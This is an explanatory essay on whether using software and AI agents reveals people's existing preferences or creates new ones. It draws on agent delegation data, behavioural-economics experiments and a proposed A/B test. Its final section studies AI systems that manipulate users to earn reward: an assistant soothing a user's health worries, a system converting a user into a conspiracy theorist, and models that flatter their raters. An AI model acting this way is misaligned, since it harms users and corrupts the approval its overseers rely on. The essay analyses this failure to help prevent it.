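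Anthropic's text, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), acknowledges that some users may have been adjusting the product to suit an existing preference for independence as they learned what the agent could do. Those users would have changed their settings without wanting anything new. People who disliked the agent are also unlikely to have reached 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more eager to delegate from the start.

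The longest turns, measured at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models do not fully explain it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and steady product improvements probably all contributed.

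Experience seems to have the opposite effect among users of Anthropic's chat assistant. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users during one week in February 2026. The longer-standing users were less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction and more likely to work on it with the assistant. They used it more for work and for a slightly wider range of tasks. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by the model itself, and the gap was about 3 points among people doing the same kinds of task.

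That remaining gap could be due to learning, but Anthropic compared different people at the same time and did not follow anyone from their first month to their sixth. It acknowledges that early users may have been more skilled from the start, and that those who got poor results may have left.

How much people delegate also varies by product. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rated how much each conversation left to the model's judgement, from 1 to 5. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, people delegated more in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, another of the company's products. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code. When both settings used the same family of models, the average gap was still 0.26 points, down from 0.37. But people who want to delegate more may choose Claude Code for that reason, so the gap doesn't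 show that switching products would change how much a given person delegates.

Second Brain's *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* summarises a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, who said that they used Claude in 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. Anthropic reports that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. Together, these averages suggest that about a sixth of all their work was extra.

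The estimate is rough because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people to choose between bands such as 0–20% and 20–40%. Someone who thought none of the work was extra had to choose the same band as someone who thought 19% was. The respondents also worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Anthropic's examples include useful but inessential tools, such as interactive dashboards, and exploratory work that would have taken too much effort to do by hand. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* likewise says that the extra work had value but had taken too much time to be practical. This suggests that people did the extra work because it had become easier. An engineer who gets a dashboard she has wanted for years, for example, has satisfied an old requirement. Using it every morning might lead her to want one for another project, but the survey did not cover this.

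Experiments with repeated observations of the same people have been very short. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), the odds that participants would choose a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22% with each successive task, a rate that would more than triple the odds over six further tasks. Trust did not rise in the same way, and the researchers could not tell whether learning, growing comfort or tiredness caused the increase in delegation. *DoubleAgents* (2025) followed ten people over two consecutive days. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people about imaginary situations and warns that their answers may change once they have experienced an agent's mistakes and benefits.

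In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call for much longer records of how people and language models interact. The controlled trials they describe lasted three to twelve weeks and dealt mainly with loneliness, companionship and emotional dependence. These trials don't show what people hand over to an agent at work, or whether what people want from it changes over time.

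In a useful study, researchers would ask new users to list every task they would delegate if an agent could do it, then follow them for a year. Some would keep the same model throughout. If users started delegating a listed task as soon as they got the agent, the likely reason would be that the agent made the task cheaper or easier to get done. If only users with newer models delegated it, the newer models would probably be the reason. A task on nobody's list could be a new want, but users might also have forgotten to list it, so the researchers would have to ask what prompted the request.

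*SWE-chat* could provide some of this evidence, because 78% of its users contributed more than one session. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, while the rate of pushback stayed fairly stable. But the number of projects more than tripled between April and September, so new users may have delegated more from the start. Comparing each developer's early and late sessions would remove that problem. Researchers would still need to check whether developers had moved their usual corrections into an instruction file, where they would no longer count as pushback.

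## Evidence on whether use reveals existing preferences or creates new ones

When the clinic's receptionist saw the white gaps and asked for a waiting list, she may have recognised something she already wanted, or seeing the gaps may have made her want it. Her request would sound the same in both cases. Economists and psychologists have argued for decades over whether experience reveals preferences or creates them, but their experiments used bets, wine and unpleasant noises instead of software.

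The economist Charles Plott argued in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) that people discover their preferences through experience. His "discovered preference hypothesis", as summarised in Sugden's *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), holds that everyone has stable and consistent preferences, but that people's decisions do not always reveal them. On this view, people facing an unfamiliar task make biased choices at first. With enough experience and enough at stake, they settle on choices that reflect what they wanted all along.

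The psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference as they choose. The wording of the question, the other options and the form of the answer can all affect what they prefer. He thinks this happens with decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job, a home or an operation. A first booking system fits that description for staff who have only used a paper diary.

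In 2008, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson took a position between these two. He argued that people have dispositions to like certain things, including some that do not exist yet, and that these dispositions stay dormant until a suitable option appears. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his article, he also argued that researchers had exaggerated how much people construct their preferences, by using methods that were likely to produce the effect. An unformed requirement resembles one of these dispositions, and Kim and colleagues assumed something similar when they built DiscoverLLM's simulated users.

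*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, argues that his notion of an "inherent" preference is unclear and that constructed preferences can also be stable. The first objection is serious because if a receptionist likes a new system's waiting list on sight, anyone can say afterwards that she was disposed to like it. That disposition explains her reaction only if a researcher can identify it before she sees the list.

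### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets such as this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance to win $4 | 1% chance to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance to win $16 | 67% chance to lose $2 | $3.94 |

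The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. If both answers came from the same underlying preference, a student who chose the safer bet would also give it the higher price. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet.

Reversals in the other direction were rarer in all three experiments:

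| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Price they named | Lowest selling price | Highest buying price | Lowest selling price |
| Played for money | No | No | Yes |
| Chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher (share of safer choices) | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| Chose the long shot but priced the safer bet higher (share of long-shot choices) | 6% | 27% | 11% |

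Carelessness does not explain the pattern well. In the third experiment, the students made each choice and set each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. One student three times chose an almost certain 400 points over a long shot at 1,600, then priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550 points and the safer bet at 400. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, he said "Yeah" when asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and his choices.

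In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same thing on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets that Slovic describes, 87% of the people who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the long shot.

The usual explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win, because both are sums of money, and do not lower it enough. People making a choice pay more attention to the chance of winning. Slovic reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were harder to convert into a price, such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass.

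Comparing users' preferences before and after a software release can mislead if the question changes. Suppose a supplier asks clinics to choose between two planned features, and a year after release asks how much they would pay to keep each one. The clinics' ranking could reverse because of the new question, even if using the features had changed nobody's mind.

Plott and David Grether listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments and designed new ones to avoid them, but the reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Participants may have become consistent because they learned what they wanted, as a supporter of discovery could argue, or because inconsistent answers lost them money, which gave them a reason to make their answers match whichever one they started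 with.

### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) showed that people can be consistent without having had a stable preference to begin with. In one experiment, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named the most they would pay. A random device picked which answer could lead to a real purchase.

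Students whose numbers were in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. They knew which of the two they liked better, but an irrelevant number had a large effect on how much they would pay for the keyboard.

An initial price also influenced people who had already experienced what they were pricing. In a second experiment, 132 people heard 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. Some then had to say whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Over the next nine rounds, everyone named the lowest payment they would accept to hear sounds of different lengths. The group first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, and the group first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40. Both groups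 wanted more for longer sounds, and the gap between them did not close.

Ariely and colleagues then had groups of six to eight people bid against each other for the chance to earn money by listening to sounds. The first suggested price was 10 cents for some groups and a dollar for others. Bids drew closer within each group, but the 10-cent and dollar groups stayed far apart, with payments averaging 8 and 59 cents a sound, respectively. Colleagues who agree about their software may likewise have copied each other, as newcomers at Project Athena may have done with their screen layouts.

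Other researchers have questioned the size of the effect. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated part of the work in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* and urged caution about striking first results. On the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones.

*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept, and found a moderate anchoring effect, weaker than in the early reports. *50 Years of Anchoring* pooled 2,603 measured effects across judgements of all kinds and found a large average effect of 0.824 standard deviations. But its published version, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, reports evidence that the effect is weaker or even absent when the starting number is random or people have a financial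 incentive. The keyboard experiment had both features, so its gap between $16 and $56 is probably not typical.

The difference between how people rank things and the amounts they put on them matters more here than the exact size of the effect. In another of the noise experiments, the suggested price changed how much people asked for but not where they ranked the sound among annoyances such as just missing a bus. The clinic's patients may be similar. They probably always preferred a short wait to a long one, so use did not teach them that. But the length of wait they would tolerate changed, and the first few same-day appointments may have set that standard much as the social security numbers set a price.

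### What experience changes

The best-known evidence that use reveals existing preferences concerns the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for something they own than they would have paid to get it. The economist John List reported in 2003 that the effect was weaker among people with more trading experience. On Plott's view, trading taught them what the goods were really worth to them. They might also have learned to think of their possessions as goods to sell, which would be a new attitude.

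In the late 1990s and early 2000s, Sugden and three colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis by looking for choices that broke the rules of expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk. Such choices often persisted even after people had gained experience by repeating the task for real money, in some cases in a market.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought that Plott's approach explained too little, even where behaviour settles. It treats rational choices as what naturally happens and uses psychology only to explain mistakes. He compared this with studying eyesight by explaining optical illusions while taking accurate vision for granted. People overestimate distances in fog, for example, because they normally use blur to judge how far away things are, so the mistake helps to explain how they judge distances correctly. By the same reasoning, when a receptionist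 finally settles on one version of a booking screen, the psychological process behind that choice still needs explaining.

### When somebody calls a design idea a requirement

In software, whether a requirement looks old or new can depend on how somebody describes it. The receptionist's waiting list was a new idea, but the clinic had presumably always wanted to fill its doctors' time, which it could also have done by phoning patients with later appointments and offering to move them forward. The software researcher Paul Ralph argued in 2013 that many stated requirements are design choices, as the waiting list was. The same difficulty applies to von Hippel and Tyre's counts, since the factory operators who made a new request for a quicker command surely already disliked wasting time.

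If Ralph is right, some disputes about whether use reveals or creates preferences can't be settled until people agree on how specifically to describe a preference. Use revealed nothing new if the preference was to "fill the doctors' time", but it revealed something new if the preference was to "offer each gap to somebody who is waiting". The second description is more useful to the developers, who have to build something specific, but it makes new requirements look more common.

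Calling something a requirement can affect what developers build. In experiments by Mohanani and colleagues, people produced less original designs when the statements they worked from were called requirements than when the same statements had a less binding label. The effect was on designers, so it is not evidence about where users' preferences come from, but it could easily limit what users get to discover. If a clinic's developers write down a receptionist's passing suggestion as a requirement, they may never show her an alternative she would have liked better.

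### A test that could separate the two

A researcher could test whether use reveals preferences or creates them by varying what people use first and then giving everyone the same range of experience. Suppose the clinic's supplier has two versions of the diary. Version A shows cancelled slots as white gaps, while version B removes the gaps and lists free times in a separate panel.

1. The supplier assigns clinics at random to start with A or B, and each uses its version for three months. It assigns whole clinics because receptionists copy their colleagues.
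2. Every clinic uses the other version for three months.
3. Every clinic gets a short refresher on both versions and chooses one.
4. The supplier offers the choice again six months later.

The result to look at is

D = P(chooses A | started with A) − P(chooses A | started with B)

If 70% of the clinics in both groups choose A, D is zero and the groups have converged, which favours discovery. If 75% of the clinics that started with A choose it, but only 45% of the others do, D is 30 percentage points. If D is still that large six months later, the version each clinic used first probably helped to create its preference. If about half of the clinics choose each version, the supplier would need about 100 clinics in each group to detect a difference of 20 percentage points, according to the sample-size formula for an A/B test.

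Even if clinics that started with different versions came to want the same things, use might still have created those preferences, because both versions might change people in the same way. Any software that fills gaps in the schedule quickly could lead patients to expect a quick appointment, whichever version their clinic used first. To test this, the supplier would need a third group that stayed on paper. An average can also hide opposite changes, if some clinics come to prefer the version they started with and others come to dislike it.

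A lasting difference could come from skill alone. At Project Athena, people kept their old window manager partly because they knew its keys, and a receptionist might likewise choose A because she is faster with it. To check, a researcher could ask her which version a new colleague who knew neither should learn. If she recommended B but kept A for herself, she would be avoiding the effort of switching. If receptionists recommended whichever version they had started with, it would seem more likely that their first version had shaped their judgement.

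In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, 44 students stated how much they would want to be paid to hear each of three different but equally unpleasant sounds. Before each sound, they saw a suggested price of 10, 50 or 90 cents, with half seeing the prices in rising order and half in falling order. By the third sound, everyone had seen all three prices, yet students who had started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, compared with 45 cents for those who had started with 10. This favours the view that use creates preferences, although the session lasted only about 25 minutes.

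Kahneman described to Sugden an informal test with the opposite result. He asked people whether they would buy a ticket if they had lost one they had already bought, and whether they would buy one if they had lost the same amount in cash. People who heard the lost-ticket question first often refused to buy another, then changed their minds after hearing the cash question. People who heard the cash question first said they would buy a ticket both times. So both groups tended to end up willing to buy a ticket in either case.

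He also described a third possible outcome. When people noticed that they had answered the same question differently depending on whether it was worded as lives saved or lives lost, they could not say which answer was right. He called them "dumbfounded". A receptionist who has tried both diaries for months might also have no settled preference to measure in the test.

### Whether the earlier or the later preference counts

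If use only reveals preferences that users already had, their later opinion is better informed and should be the basis for judging the system. If use creates preferences, users can also come to approve of a system because it changed what they want.

The philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, in which people adjust their wants to what they can get. His example is the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The clinic's patients may have accepted a fortnight's wait because nobody had offered them anything better. If so, their contentment was weak evidence that the paper diary served them well. But people can adapt to poor software too. A receptionist may stop minding a clumsy screen after a year, and that later preference is no more trustworthy than the patients' earlier one.

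The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses transformative experiences, such as having a child, which teach people something they could only learn by having the experience and also change what they care about. Someone deciding whether to have such an experience cannot simply consult her present preferences, since she may not keep them. Booking software is unlikely to change anyone this much, but handing nearly all of her programming to an agent might change an engineer. Beforehand she may care about writing code herself, and a year later she may care only about finishing projects and not miss writing code. Both preferences would be sincere, and it is not obvious which one should count.

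Kahneman suggested letting people decide this for themselves. In his correspondence with Sugden, he said that people often feel that some of their choices, such as those made calmly and with time to think, express their "true self" better than others. Sugden was more doubtful. He thought people's views about which self is the true one might change with the circumstances in which they are asked. The engineer could still write down in advance what she would regard as a bad result and read the note a year later. It would remind her of what she used to value, but she might decide she had been wrong.

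### Systems that can change the person who judges them

Developers who train an AI system to please its users have to decide whether to judge it by the users' earlier or later preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some. If its developers trained the assistant to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it might learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

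Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a reward function that can change. Let θₜ be the person's state of mind at step t, aₜ the system's action, and R(θ, a) the value that the person in state θ gives to action a. The system may affect θ as well as the world. In simplified form, three possible goals for a system that acts for H steps are

real-time reward = the sum of R(θₜ, aₜ) over all steps

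initial reward = the sum of R(θ₀, aₜ) over all steps

final reward = the sum of R(θ_H, aₜ) over all steps

The formulas differ only in which of the person's opinions they use. The first uses the opinion she holds at each step, the second uses the one she held at the start, and the third uses the one she holds at the end.

Their simplest example has two states. Bob is either in his natural state or a conspiracy theorist, and at each step the system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to normal. The natural Bob values being shown the theories at −100. The conspiracy theorist values it at +100. If the system shows them at every one of H steps, Bob's real-time reward is

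−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

which is positive once H is more than 2. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does best by converting Bob at once, since his later enthusiasm outweighs his first objection.

| Goal | What the system does if Bob starts in his natural state |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Converts him if it plans more than two steps ahead |
| Final reward | Converts him even if it has only one step, because the converted Bob judges it |
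| Initial reward | Leaves him alone |
| No state of Bob's mind may judge the result worse than inaction | Does nothing |

Initial reward, which looks safest in this table, would also preserve a bad starting point. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded his preferences, the system would keep him one, and would convert him again if he stopped believing the theories. Initial reward can also push people away from their starting preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition persuades him to become one, and he finds that he hates it. The assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

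Carroll and colleagues link these goals to existing ways of training AI systems. Recommendation systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to optimising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Language models are usually trained on human ratings, which is closer to optimising final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. A model can then score well by winning the rater over, for example with flattery, as the GPT-4o update did.

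Making the system plan less far ahead helps in Bob's case, since converting him benefits the system only from the third step. It does not help with clickbait, which benefits the system immediately but loses the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait, and this was one reason YouTube tried longer planning. No single planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

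The rewards also don't establish which influence is bad. Suppose Bob is a child who hates his first piano lesson and loves the later ones. The rewards could be exactly the same, yet most people would be glad that the teacher persisted. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make the influence look desirable. To tell a good piano teacher from a bad recommendation system, developers therefore need information that the model leaves out, such as whether Bob understood what was happening and could have stopped it.

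The paper compares eight goals and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. The strictest goal allows a plan only if, in every state of mind the system could bring about, the person would judge it at least as good as doing nothing. A plan is ruled out if the person would judge it worse in even one of those states, so the system can do nothing for Bob.

Carroll and colleagues invented these examples and chose the numbers in them, so the examples show that a goal can reward influence but not how often real systems exert it. Measuring that requires knowing how people would have changed without the system, which is also the baseline the model uses to define influence. Google's experiments on users who learned to ignore advertisements had a comparison group for this, but few other products do. Carroll and colleagues also accept that there may be no single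 correct goal. They take some comfort in the way people help friends whose wishes change, usually in ways both find acceptable, without a theory of how to do it.
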